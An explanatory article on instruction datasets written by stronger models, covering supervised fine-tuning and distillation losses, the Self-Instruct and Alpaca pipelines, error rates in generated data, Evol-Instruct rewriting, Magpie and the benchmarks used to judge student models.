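# Instruction datasets written by stronger models: how they are made, why their quality differs, and what benchmarks show

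## How one model's answers become another model's training data

An instruction dataset is a collection of requests paired with answers. Developers use it to turn a language model that only continues text into one that answers questions and carries out tasks. People wrote the early datasets by hand, but in late 2022 researchers began having a stronger model write the answers, and often the requests too, at a small fraction of the cost. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the training that follows pretraining, judges that for ordinary instruction data the newer method "has largely won", with exceptions among the hardest reasoning problems. The datasets have also grown. Alpaca, which Stanford researchers released in 2023, has roughly 10 million tokens of training text (a token is a word or a piece of a word), while OpenThoughts 3, a 2025 collection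 of long worked solutions, has on the order of 10 billion.

### What a base model does with an instruction

A base model is trained only to predict text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next; software picks one, appends it and repeats. Nothing in this training marks a request as something to fulfil. In one of Lambert's examples, a base model given a question about the French capital continues with questions about the German and Italian ones, as if the text were a quiz sheet.

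The model often has the relevant knowledge anyway. Lambert gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta, the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It completed the sentence with George W. Bush, then went on to mention Jeb Bush, John McCain, an executive order and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, an instruction-following model built on the same base, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped. One way around the problem is to phrase the request as the start of a document that would contain the answer. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) gives the example of typing "This is a 1000 word essay on...", though a user would rather just ask for the essay.

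According to Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, a base model is closer to following instructions than its output suggests. They compared the base model Llama-2-7B with a copy they had fine-tuned on 1,030 request-and-answer pairs. A judge model rated the base model's answer better in 2.4% of comparisons, where 50% would mean parity. But the base model gave the right answer to a request a higher probability than the answer to a random other request 80.4% of the time, compared with 77.4% for the fine-tuned model, so it could already match answers to requests about as well. They attribute the base model's poor output to some continuation that was not an answer having an even higher probability.

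Very crude training was enough to raise the model's win rate. When Hewitt and colleagues fine-tuned it on answers alone, with the requests deleted, it won 43.3% of comparisons against a copy trained on both requests and answers. Training only on poems brought the win rate to about 23%, while training on chess games did not help (2.1%). Even with no training, applying three hand-written rules brought it to 24.4%. The rules raised the probability of stopping as the text got longer, penalised repetition, and shifted the probabilities of 15 words. Llama-2's pretraining text may already have contained instruction data, but the results were similar for OLMo-7B, whose developers did not deliberately include any.

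Basic instruction following is therefore easy to obtain, so a model's ability to answer questions after training on a dataset is weak evidence that the dataset is good. Some datasets lead to much better answers than others, and that difference needs explaining.

### Supervised fine-tuning and its loss

The standard procedure is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), further training in which a model learns to predict, token by token, a given answer (the *response*) to a request (the *instruction*). The *teacher* model writes the responses, and the *student* model trains on them. *Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset as a set of pairs $(x_i, y_i)$, where $y_i$ is the teacher's output on instruction $x_i$. The instruction may come from the teacher or from another source. The paper cites a commercial example, Meta's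 Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter student that learned from the responses of a 405-billion-parameter teacher.

Before training, software wraps each pair in a fixed template: a marker that opens the user's turn, the instruction, a marker that opens the assistant's turn, the response, and a marker that ends it. The student learns to predict the end marker along with the rest, and this is how it learns to stop. For an instruction $x$ and a response of $T$ tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the loss is

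$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $p_\theta$ is the student's probability, $\theta$ stands for its parameters and $y_{<t}$ for the response tokens before position $t$. Each term is the *surprisal* of one token, which is high when the student did not expect it. Training adjusts $\theta$ to lower the sum, averaged over the dataset.

Suppose the instruction asks for the capital of France and the teacher's response is "It is Paris", followed by the end marker. The calculation below uses natural logarithms and invented probabilities for the student before and after some training.

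| Response token | Probability before | Surprisal before | Probability after | Surprisal after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It | 0.20 | 1.61 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| is | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Paris | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| end marker | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| Total loss | | 2.92 | | 1.07 |

The student's chance of producing exactly this response, found by multiplying the probabilities, has risen from 5.4% to about 34%.

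The table omits the instruction's tokens. The student receives them as input, and every later prediction depends on them, but the training code multiplies their loss by zero. This is called *prompt masking*, and it is done so that the student learns to write responses rather than imitate users. *Jais and Jais-chat* (2023), on a family of Arabic-centred models, attributes the same choice to Alpaca. Masking is more a convention than a necessity. Hewitt and colleagues cite 2024 work by Shi and others that got better results by training on the instruction and response together. Apart from the mask, the loss is the same as in pretraining, though developers use a lower learning rate. In OLMo 2, an open model that Lambert uses as an example, the peak learning rate was thirty times lower in SFT than in pretraining.

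The largest entry in the table belongs to "It", which carries no information about France. "The capital is Paris" would have been just as good an answer, but the loss penalizes the student for not predicting the teacher's wording. The loss also doesn't measure truth, so the student would have learned "It is Lyon" just as readily if the teacher had written that. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026), a paper on models that operate websites, describes the teacher's text as a mixture of two signals, its decisions and its surface style, and SFT trains the student on both at once. Every token adds a term to the loss, so long responses supply more of the training signal than short ones. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (Wang, Ivison and colleagues, 2023) compared twelve datasets whose average response lengths differed by a factor of up to about fifteen.

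### Learning from text and learning from probabilities

Researchers also use the word *distillation* for SFT on a teacher's responses. The term had a narrower meaning first. In classical knowledge distillation, which Hinton and colleagues described in 2015, the student sees the teacher's whole probability distribution and learns to match it. For a language model that means a distribution over the entire vocabulary at every position:

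$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KD}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t}\sum_{k} q(k \mid x, y_{<t}) \, \log p_\theta(k \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $q$ is the teacher's probability and $k$ runs over all tokens in the vocabulary. (Practitioners often flatten both distributions first, so that the teacher's less likely choices carry more weight.)

The first position of the Paris example shows how the extra information helps. Suppose the teacher gives "It" a probability of 0.5, "The" 0.3 and "Paris" 0.2, while the student starts with 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The distillation loss at that position is 0.5 × 1.61 + 0.3 × 0.69 + 0.2 × 1.20, or about 1.25, and it is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. If the student trains only on the text, which begins with "It", the loss is 1.61, and training keeps raising the probability of "It" towards 1, even though the teacher would have begun with another word half the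 time.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) shows that the second case is a limit of the first. When the student can see only the token the teacher produced, $q$ is 1 on that token and 0 on every other, and the distillation loss becomes the SFT loss. The two losses also agree on average. If the teacher answered the same instruction many times, "It" would open about half of the responses, and the student's probability for "It" would move towards 0.5. But a dataset commonly holds one response per instruction, so the student sees only one sample. Lambert recounts that Kim and Rush made a similar approximation in 2016. Matching the teacher over whole sequences would require summing over every possible output, so they used one high-probability output from the teacher instead.

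The makers of closed models let outsiders see text and little else. OpenAI's chat completion interface returns log-probabilities for at most 20 tokens per position, according to its reference page, *Create chat completion*, while vocabularies of 100,000 tokens or more are common. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024) suggests that providers withhold the rest because full outputs are large and expensive to send, and perhaps also to prevent abuse, since outsiders could use them for distillation. The same paper describes a way to reconstruct a full distribution from partial ones, which requires $v/(k-1)$ calls for a vocabulary of $v$ tokens and $k$ visible probabilities. With 100,000 tokens and 20 probabilities, that would be more than 5,000 calls per position, too many for building a dataset.

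Even the text a teacher model returns can be incomplete. Reasoning models write a long *reasoning trace* before they answer, but OpenAI provides only summaries of these traces, according to its developer guide *Reasoning models*. A dataset of full traces therefore requires a teacher model whose full traces are available.

With an open-weight teacher, researchers can compute the full distribution themselves. Many still train on the teacher's text, which works between any two models, whereas matching token by token often requires the teacher and student to split text into the same tokens. But during SFT the student only continues passages that the teacher began, while in use it has to continue its own, including any mistakes. *On-policy distillation* addresses this by having the student write and the teacher score each token. Lambert counts Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro among the leading models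 trained with newer forms of distillation broadly like this. The usual version requires the teacher's probabilities. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) tries to do without them by training a second model to tell the teacher's responses from the student's and rewarding the student for responses that this model scores highly. For closed teachers, though, plain SFT on their responses remains the standard method, as *SODA* (2026) notes.

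### How researchers test the student

To evaluate a dataset, researchers fine-tune a student model on it and test the student on benchmarks. In some benchmarks, a strong model acts as a judge, comparing the student's answer to each request with an answer from a fixed baseline and picking the better one. The score is the *win rate*, the share of comparisons that the student wins.

AlpacaEval compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model on 805 instructions drawn from five earlier test sets. The first version uses text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022, as the baseline. AlpacaEval 2 uses the much stronger GPT-4 Turbo, so win rates from the two versions are not comparable. AlpacaEval 2 also reports a length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for differences in answer length. Arena-Hard has 500 difficult user queries and uses an early GPT-4 as the baseline.

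Other benchmarks have an answer key, or run the student's code to see whether it works:

- MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) asks multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary to professional level. It mostly measures factual knowledge.
- GSM8K consists of grade-school mathematics word problems, and only the final number counts.
- BBH (BIG-Bench Hard) is a set of 23 difficult tasks from a larger collection, BIG-Bench, and serves as a test of general reasoning.
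- HumanEval gives the student a written description of a function and runs the program it writes against test cases.
- AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a competition for strong secondary-school students. Each paper has 15 problems with whole-number answers from 0 to 999, so a single problem moves the score by almost 7 points.

The strongest current models score near the maximum on most answer-key tests, so these tests no longer distinguish between them well. The tests can still distinguish between small student models trained on different data.

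### The parts of a dataset that can vary

Datasets used to train the same student, with the same loss and tests, can still differ in their instructions, responses, teacher and selection. The instructions determine which tasks the student is trained on, how hard they are and how much they repeat one another. A response may be a bare answer, an explanation or thousands of tokens of reasoning, and the same teacher can often write any of these, depending on the prompt. The teacher may be the most capable model available or a small open one. Selection covers everything done to the data between generation and training. Van Duijn and colleagues list removing near-duplicates, removing text to which a reference model assigns low probability, checking the format, and scoring with a judge or reward model.

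In published datasets these usually change together, so it is hard to tell which one caused a better result. Some experiments separate them. Xu and colleagues, for example, collected responses to the same 100,000 instructions from a range of teacher models, then fine-tuned the same five base models on the resulting datasets.

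## Self-Instruct and Alpaca: 52,000 examples from 175 seed tasks

Before 2023, most public instruction datasets recycled academic language tasks, such as sentiment classification, for which people had written instructions. These datasets took a lot of labour to make and left out much of what users ask for. In *SELF-INSTRUCT*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) had a language model write the tasks as well as the responses. The teacher and the student were both GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter base model, so a more capable teacher could not explain any improvement. A few months later, a Stanford group simplified the procedure, switched to a stronger teacher and trained a much smaller student, Alpaca. These models are long obsolete, but both groups published their data and methods in detail.

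### How Self-Instruct generated its tasks

The procedure started from 175 seed tasks, which Wang and colleagues wrote with their labmates. Each task had an instruction and one worked example, which contained a response and, if the task needed it, an input such as a paragraph to summarise.

Since a base model only continues text, the prompt was an unfinished list. It opened with the line "Come up with a series of tasks:", gave eight numbered instructions and ended at "Task 9:". GPT-3 continued the list, and the software stopped it if it reached Task 16. Six of the eight instructions came at random from the human-written seeds, and two came from GPT-3's own earlier output, which added variety.

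GPT-3 then labeled each new instruction as a classification task or not. A classification task, such as deciding whether a review is positive or negative, has a small, fixed set of possible answers. The prompt for this second step contained 31 labeled seed instructions as examples, 12 for classification tasks and 19 for other tasks.

Whether a task was classification determined the order in which GPT-3 wrote the rest of the example. For ordinary tasks, it wrote an input first and then the response. For classification tasks, this *input-first* order produced examples skewed towards one label. When the task was to detect grammatical errors, for instance, GPT-3 mostly wrote grammatical sentences. Wang and colleagues therefore used an *output-first* order for classification, in which GPT-3 listed the possible labels and then wrote an input to fit each one, for example a complaint about a superhero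 film for "negative". The student still trained on these examples with the label last.

Finally, a set of filters removed bad or repetitive material. The surviving instructions joined the pool, and the cycle began again.

### The similarity filter

The main filter compared each new instruction with every instruction already in the pool and kept it only if the similarity was below 0.7 in every case. The measure was ROUGE-L, which counts shared wording. It uses the longest common subsequence (LCS) of two texts, meaning the longest series of words that appears in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. Dividing the length of this series by the length of each text gives two fractions. The usual form of the score, which the Stanford Alpaca code also uses, is their harmonic mean:

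$$F = \frac{2 \cdot \mathrm{LCS}(a, b)}{|a| + |b|}$$

where $|a|$ and $|b|$ are the numbers of words in the two texts.

Suppose the pool contains "Write a short poem about the sea" and GPT-3 generates "Write a short story about the sea". Six of the seven words match in order, so $F$ = 12/14, or about 0.86, and the filter rejects the new instruction, even though writing a story is a different task from writing a poem. If GPT-3 instead generates "Compose a few lines of verse on the ocean", the task is almost the same as the original, but the two instructions share only "a" and "the". One has nine words and the other seven, so $F$ = 4/16 = 0.25, and the filter accepts it. The filter therefore guarantees varied wording, but it varies the tasks only to the extent that differently worded instructions describe different tasks.

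Simpler rules dropped instructions that were too long or too short, or that mentioned images or graphs, which a text model cannot handle. They also dropped duplicate examples and examples that gave the same input different responses. This left 52,445 instructions with 82,439 examples. The responses averaged only 19 words. Generating the data cost about $600, and fine-tuning GPT-3 on it cost $338.

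### How much of the data was wrong

One Self-Instruct author checked 200 random instructions, with one example for each. The instruction described a valid task in 92% of cases, the input suited the instruction in 79%, and the response was correct and acceptable in 58%. Only 54% of the examples were valid in all three fields.

Some of the failures are recognisably those of a model that continues text. GPT-3 answered "What is your salary?" with a few lines of Python that return a salary. Another task was to find the best-paid of several job candidates, but the input listed numbers without labels showing which were salaries, and the response was just "Highest salary". The audit may also have been lenient, since Wang and colleagues present as fully valid an explanation of how to tie shoelaces in which the reader wraps the lace around the shoe several times and tucks in the end.

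Honovich, Scialom and colleagues (2022) found a similar error rate in *Unnatural Instructions*, a dataset they built in parallel using text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had already trained to follow instructions. They also checked 200 examples and found 56.5% correct. Another 21.5% had wrong responses, and 17.5% had inputs that did not match their task.

### What the student gained

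Wang and colleagues tested the fine-tuned GPT-3 on 119 tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, a benchmark of academic language tasks, with 100 questions per task. They scored each answer by its ROUGE-L overlap with a reference answer, this time on a scale of 0 to 100. In the table below, InstructGPT-001 is OpenAI's instruction-following version of GPT-3, trained on private user data and human-written labels. T0 is an earlier model trained on academic datasets with human-written prompts.

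| Model | Training data for instructions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | none | 6.8 |
| T5-LM (11 billion parameters) | none | 25.7 |
| GPT-3 | T0's training data | 37.9 |
| GPT-3 | Self-Instruct | 39.9 |
| InstructGPT-001 | OpenAI's private data | 40.8 |
| GPT-3 | the benchmark's own training tasks | 49.5 |
| GPT-3 | Self-Instruct and the benchmark's training tasks | 51.6 |

A gain of 33 points, to within a point of OpenAI's model, was a striking result for $600 of generated text, but some of the gain, possibly much of it, must reflect learning to stop. Untuned GPT-3 scored only 6.8, while T5-LM, a base model with a fraction of the parameters, scored almost four times as much. Wang and colleagues found that untuned GPT-3 usually produced irrelevant, repetitive text and failed to stop at the right point, which ROUGE-L penalises heavily. If the reference answer is the single word "positive"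 and a model writes "positive" followed by 99 other words, it scores 2/101, or about 2 out of 100, whereas a model that writes only "positive" scores 100.

The results of the second test are harder to explain that way. Wang and colleagues wrote 252 new instructions modelled on what users might want, including emails, social media posts and programs. Two of the researchers rated the answers on a four-level scale without knowing which model had written each one. If the top two levels count as acceptable, the Self-Instruct model's share of acceptable answers came within 5 percentage points of InstructGPT-001's. It was well above that of copies of GPT-3 trained on 50,000 examples from either of the two human-made datasets in the table.

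### Why training on wrong examples can help

A base model may have learned the answer to a question but not give it when asked. An example with a false answer can still show the model what an answer looks like and where it ends. Wang and colleagues make a similar argument, noting that most of the faulty examples had the right format or were partly correct.

*DONKII* (Weber-Genzel, Litschko and colleagues, 2023), a study of errors in instruction datasets, quotes an example from Alpaca's data that asks for the mean of 3, 4, 6, 10 and 11. The response explains that the mean is the sum divided by the number of values, and correctly states that the sum is 34 and that there are five values, but it gives the mean as 6.4 instead of 6.8. The wrong digit occurs twice. Because the loss is computed token by token, it pushes the student towards a mistake only at those two digits, and the other tokens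 all belong to a good explanation.

Scores on Super-NaturalInstructions depend heavily on answer format. Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, fine-tuned a small T5 model on the benchmark's training tasks. With one training example per task, the share of its classification answers that were permitted labels rose from 27% to 97%, and its accuracy rose from 13% to 43%. They calculated that picking a permitted label at random would score 42.6%. Nearly all of the early gain could therefore have come from learning which answers were allowed, and examples with wrong labels would probably have taught that too.

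Errors also seem to do less harm when they have little in common. Weber-Genzel and colleagues trained two copies of a 3-billion-parameter model on about 7,000 examples, about 8% of which were wrong in one version and corrected in the other. The copy trained on the errors scored 35.7 and the other scored 35.9. The first copy even answered some questions correctly after seeing wrong answers to them in training. By contrast, T0's training data included one question template that always came with an empty response, and T0 always returned nothing when Weber-Genzel and colleagues used that template. They describe the training experiment as preliminary, and its 8% error rate is far below the 46% of faulty examples in Self-Instruct, so it doesn't show how much Self-Instruct's errors harm a model.

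Studies of reasoning traces provide similar evidence. *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B only on traces that ended in a wrong answer, and its average score still rose from 30.7% to 43.8%. A larger student, though, scored higher after training on traces with correct answers than on traces with wrong ones (53.5% against 50.3%). *Shape of Thought* (2025) reports that training on model-written traces with wrong answers can even work better than training on correct traces written by people, and suggests this is because the model-written traces are closer to what the student would write itself. If so, this would have helped Self-Instruct, where the student had written all the responses.

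A model that already answers well has much less to gain. In *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025), GPT-4o, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, got worse after fine-tuning on almost any mixture with a significant share of wrong answers. It came close to its original performance only when at least 90% of the answers were correct. These results do not contradict those for GPT-3, because GPT-4o did not need to learn the format. But they mean that data good enough for a base model can make an instruction-tuned model worse.

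### More data or better responses

Wang and colleagues also varied the dataset in two experiments. In one, they fine-tuned GPT-3 on subsets of different sizes and repeated the human ratings on the 252 instructions. The ratings improved with size but almost levelled off after 16,000 instructions, less than a third of the total. On Super-NaturalInstructions, the gains levelled off after a few hundred instructions. Wang and colleagues suggest that adding more generated tasks didn't help because they were too different from the benchmark's. The early plateau could also mean that scores on the benchmark depend mostly on format, which a few hundred examples are enough to teach.

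In the other experiment, the researchers kept every instruction and input but had text-davinci-003, the best general-purpose model available to them, write new responses. GPT-3 fine-tuned on this version did 10% better in the human ratings, whereas adding more instructions at that dataset size gave almost no improvement. The new responses presumably contained fewer errors, but they also differed in length and style, and the experiment cannot separate these effects. Still, the result strongly suggested that the responses were the weak part of the dataset and that having a better model write them was an easy way to improve it.

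### Alpaca's shorter procedure

The Stanford group used that better teacher from the start. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, in *Alpaca*, their announcement of March 2023, described a student that they had fine-tuned from LLaMA 7B, a base model Meta had recently released. They began with the same 175 seed tasks. The project's repository at Stanford lists five changes to the Self-Instruct procedure:

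- text-davinci-003 replaced GPT-3 as the teacher.
- A new prompt told the teacher explicitly what the tasks should be like, which made sense now that the teacher could follow instructions.
- The teacher wrote 20 tasks per request, which greatly reduced the cost.
- Classification tasks no longer had a procedure of their own.
- Each instruction came with a single example, where Self-Instruct had generated two or three.

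The code shows further differences. Each prompt contained three complete seed tasks, and the teacher wrote new instructions, inputs and responses in one continuous text. Only the human-written seeds were used as examples in prompts, though the 0.7 filter still compared new instructions with previously generated ones. The code also discarded any instruction that began "Write a program", because the teacher tended to add those words to existing tasks, which made it unclear whether the response should be a program or its result.

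The sampling temperature may have affected the quality of Alpaca's responses and could explain some of the wrong sums in the data. By default, the code sampled at temperature 1, which means the teacher drew each token at random according to its probabilities. Self-Instruct had used temperature 0 for its inputs and responses, so GPT-3 favoured the most probable token at each step. Randomness helps produce varied tasks, but Alpaca's teacher wrote the tasks and responses in one pass, so the same randomness applied to its arithmetic.

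The Alpaca dataset contained 52,002 examples, about 40% of them with an input, and cost less than $500 to generate. Fine-tuning LLaMA 7B on it took three hours on eight A100 GPUs and cost less than $100. Self-Instruct had also been inexpensive, but it fine-tuned a model that only OpenAI could host, while Alpaca used one small enough for a university group to train and run.

The stronger teacher did not remove the errors. Stanford Alpaca's datasheet, *Alpaca Instruction Following Dataset*, warns that some instructions may have no good response. Among the examples Weber-Genzel and colleagues give, one instruction asks for a summary of a New York Times article but supplies only a web address, which text-davinci-003 could not open, so it made up a summary. Another input mentions a dataset of 500 people's incomes without including it, and the response is "The mean income is $50,000." Unlike arithmetic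 slips, these errors follow a pattern in which the teacher invents the missing material. Given what happened with T0's empty responses, a student could plausibly learn to do the same.

### The 90 to 89 comparison

Alpaca became famous largely because of one blind evaluation. Its five student authors compared its answers with text-davinci-003's on the user-style instructions from Self-Instruct. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and lost 89. Taori and colleagues wrote that the result surprised them, given how small the model was and the modest amount of data.

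A score of 90 out of 179 is 50.3%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 43% to 58% if the comparisons are independent. This makes a large gap unlikely in how these five people rated answers to this kind of request, but Alpaca could still be somewhat worse. The announcement does not account for the other 73 of the set's 252 instructions, which may have been ties. The interval leaves out differences between training runs. According to the Stanford Hashimoto Group's *Alpaca Model Card*, the group trained only one model of each size and had no good sense of how much the results would vary.

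Two months later the same group published a larger test in *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023), with 805 instructions, including the original 252, and 16 crowdworkers who had passed a screening test. The crowdworkers preferred Alpaca to text-davinci-003 in 40.7% of comparisons, with a standard error of 1.7 points. They preferred LLaMA 7B without fine-tuning in only 6.5%. So training on the 52,000 examples had greatly improved the model, but the crowdworkers preferred its teacher after all. A version trained on only 10,000 of the examples reached 44.3%, which agrees with the plateau that Wang and colleagues had seen.

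Neither test could show that Alpaca had its teacher's abilities, because the instructions were mostly short, open-ended requests and the judges chose the answer they preferred. Alpaca looked much weaker on questions with definite answers. When Kung and Peng tested it on the classification tasks in Super-NaturalInstructions, it got 45.1% right, far above LLaMA 7B's 4.4% but hardly better than the 42.6% from guessing among the permitted labels. Alpaca did use the instructions on tasks that required longer answers. When Kung and Peng removed the task descriptions from these tasks, its score fell from 44.4 to 34.8.

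Taori and colleagues reported several of Alpaca's failures. It gave Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, which it had not been since 1974, and it seemed to make things up more often than text-davinci-003. Judges in a preference test can easily miss such errors if they do not check the facts. Alpaca could also produce well-written misinformation, toxic text and stereotypes. The group limited it to academic research because of LLaMA's licence, OpenAI's ban on using its outputs to build competing models, and the lack of adequate safety measures. They later took down the public demo, citing hosting costs and the shortcomings of their content filters. The dataset stayed online, and within months other researchers had replaced its responses with GPT-4's and, in a project named AlpaGasus, filtered out its weaker examples.

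## Other ways to obtain instructions: rewriting, sampling and collecting

A better teacher model improved Alpaca's responses but did not widen the range of its instructions. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) reports that Alpaca's instructions averaged about 20 tokens, while messages on ShareGPT, a website where people posted their conversations with ChatGPT, averaged 94.

Self-Instruct tends to produce short, easy and similar instructions, because the teacher imitates a few brief seed tasks and nothing in the procedure favours harder tasks. Writing 20 tasks per request probably also kept Alpaca's instructions short. A more capable model does not solve the problem. *Magpie* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) ran Self-Instruct with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a much later chat model, and found that most of its 100,000 instructions still followed the patterns of the seed tasks. It adds that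 variety tends to fall as a synthetic dataset grows.

Researchers have tried rewriting existing instructions to make them harder, sampling new ones from a chat model without any seeds, and collecting questions from real users.

### Evol-Instruct

*WizardLM* (2023) introduced Evol-Instruct, in which a model rewrites each instruction over several rounds. The researchers started from Alpaca's 52,000 instructions and used ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo) as the rewriter. In each round, the software picked one of six prompts at random for each instruction. Five of them are "in-depth" operations, which make the task harder:

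- add a constraint or requirement;
- deepen the question, or broaden what it asks about;
- replace general concepts with more specific ones;
- ask explicitly for several steps of reasoning, if the task needs only a few simple ones;
- add structured input, such as a database table, a piece of code or a web page.

In these prompts, the researchers ask for a version that is only "a bit harder" and that people can still understand and answer. They limit each rewrite to 10 to 20 extra words because they expected a dataset full of extremely complex instructions to make the student generalise worse. In the sixth prompt, the "in-breadth" operation, they ask for a completely new instruction from the same domain that is rarer but about as long and difficult.

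The table follows an invented instruction through three rounds of in-depth rewriting.

| Round | Operation | Instruction | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | Plan a dinner for my friends. | 6 |
| 1 | Add constraints | Plan a dinner for my friends that costs under $40 and takes no more than an hour to cook. | 19 |
| 2 | Make concrete | Plan a three-course Italian dinner for six friends, two of them vegan, that costs under $40 and takes no more than an hour to cook on two gas burners. | 29 |
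| 3 | Add reasoning steps | The same, followed by: Give a minute-by-minute schedule and show how the ingredient costs add up to the total. | 44 |

Almost any menu would answer the first version. By the third round, the response has to satisfy several conditions, some of which conflict. If the software had picked the in-breadth operation in round 1, it might have produced "Plan a banquet for visiting beekeepers."

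ChatGPT also wrote the responses, and four rules then removed failed rewrites. A rewrite failed if ChatGPT judged it equal to the previous version, or if it copied phrases such as "rewritten prompt" from the prompt that asked for the rewrite. It also failed if the response contained "sorry" and had fewer than 80 words, or if the response consisted only of punctuation and very common words. After a failure, the earlier version returned to the pool to be rewritten again in the next round.

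Four rounds took 624,000 calls to ChatGPT and produced a dataset of about 250,000 instructions, including the originals. If no rewrites had failed, there would have been 260,000, so the rules rejected only about 5% of them. The rules are also fairly weak, since they check only whether ChatGPT attempted an answer, not whether it was right. Harder instructions presumably led to more wrong answers.

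To test the data, the researchers fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on 70,000 of the examples and named the resulting model WizardLM. They compared it with Vicuna, a model of the same size trained on about 70,000 ShareGPT conversations. Human annotators preferred WizardLM more often than Vicuna. The margin was 12.4 percentage points on 218 instructions that the WizardLM team had chosen to cover all levels of difficulty, and 3.8 points on the 80 mostly easier questions from Vicuna's own test. Both models were trained on ChatGPT's responses, so the instructions are a likely cause of the difference, though Vicuna's data also contained multi-turn conversations.

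On the hardest instructions, annotators preferred WizardLM to ChatGPT, its teacher model, by 42.9% to 35.0%. This result is more surprising but probably less reliable. GPT-4, used as a judge, rated ChatGPT higher on the same instructions. *WizardLM* attributes the disagreement partly to people's preference for tidy formatting.

### Automatic rewriting rules

Rewriting rules that suit one subject may not suit another. For example, demanding a faster algorithm makes a programming task harder but makes no sense for a request for advice. Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Instruction Evolving for Large Language Models*, had a model design the rules. The rewriting model starts with a prompt to list ways of making an instruction harder, plan a combination of them, carry out the plan and review the result. A second model, the optimizer, examines a small batch of instructions after several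 rounds of rewriting, describes what went wrong and revises the prompt. It produces several revisions, and the software keeps the one with the lowest failure rate on a separate set of instructions.

The software detects failures from the responses. If a response includes "please provide", for example, the rewrite has probably lost information the task needs. Zeng and colleagues also found rewrites of mathematics problems that contradicted the original, added irrelevant details or contained unrealistic calculations.

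They tested the method on the training questions of GSM8K. With GPT-4 as both rewriter and optimizer, Mistral-7B scored 70.7% after training on the automatically designed rewrites, compared with 63.2% for hand-designed Evol-Instruct and 56.9% for the original questions. The search for a better prompt used only about 2,000 examples and a few thousand extra model calls. But on AlpacaEval, Mistral-7B did better with the hand-designed method (86.7% against 84.4%). In a test with GPT-3.5 as the rewriter, GSM8K scores fell quickly after 12 revisions of the prompt, perhaps because it had accumulated unnecessary instructions.

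### Smaller models as rewriters

A smaller model can produce more useful rewritten instructions than a larger one. In *Smaller Language Models Are Better Instruction Evolvers*, Hui, Zhao and colleagues (2024) compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with its 70-billion-parameter version as rewriters. A third model, Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct, wrote all the responses, so only the instructions differed. They fine-tuned six base models on each dataset and measured instruction following, mathematics and programming. Models trained on the smaller rewriter's data did better on 42 of the 48 reported scores. Many of the gains were small, and several of the scores come from the same test, but a similar comparison of Qwen-2 models with 7 and 72 billion parameters also favoured the smaller one.

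Hui and colleagues suggest that large models follow the rewriting prompt too closely. At each position, the 70B model gave its most likely token a higher probability than the 8B model did, so its rewrites varied less. The 8B model also increased difficulty faster. Its instructions were more complex after two rounds than the 70B model's were after three, so comparing the models after the same number of rounds compares instructions of different difficulty.

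By the third round, the smaller model had made the Alpaca instructions too hard. Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct rated nearly 70% of the rewritten instructions "very hard", and Llama-3-8B's scores for instruction following and programming dropped sharply when it was trained on them. The best number of rounds therefore depends on which model does the rewriting.

Zeng and colleagues' results seem to suggest the opposite. With their automatic method, replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 as the rewriter raised the GSM8K score from 64.4% to 70.7%. But the rewriter apparently also wrote the responses, so better responses may explain some or all of the gain. Hui and colleagues' evidence is more direct, but it covers only two model families and a few kinds of task.

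### Magpie

Magpie, a method by Xu and colleagues, doesn't need the starting set of instructions that Evol-Instruct does. It gives a chat model an input that stops right after the marker that opens the user's turn in the chat template. In a great many of the model's training examples, a user's message follows this marker, so the most natural continuation is a question that a user might ask.

Generating an example takes two steps:

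1. The software gives the model only the opening of the user's turn. The model writes a question and then the marker that ends it, at which point generation stops.
2. The software puts the question into a complete template, adds the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and has the same model write the response.

Repeating the first step with random sampling gives a different question each time. Xu and colleagues used temperatures from 1.0 to 1.25. Higher temperatures made the questions more varied and difficult but slightly reduced their quality. The model always chose the most probable token when generating responses.

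Xu and colleagues report that Magpie produces good questions even from models trained with prompt masking, which is the usual practice. This result is somewhat puzzling. They suspect that the models retain an implicit memory of the instructions they saw, but leave the question open. Pretraining may also help, since a base model has already learned what questions look like.

The group generated 3 million examples with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which cost $0.12 per 1,000 at cloud prices, and 1 million with the 70B version, which cost $1.10 per 1,000. Alpaca cost up to about $9.60 per 1,000. Nearly all of Magpie's computing time went into the responses. For the 3 million examples, generating the questions took 1.55 hours and generating the responses took 50 hours.

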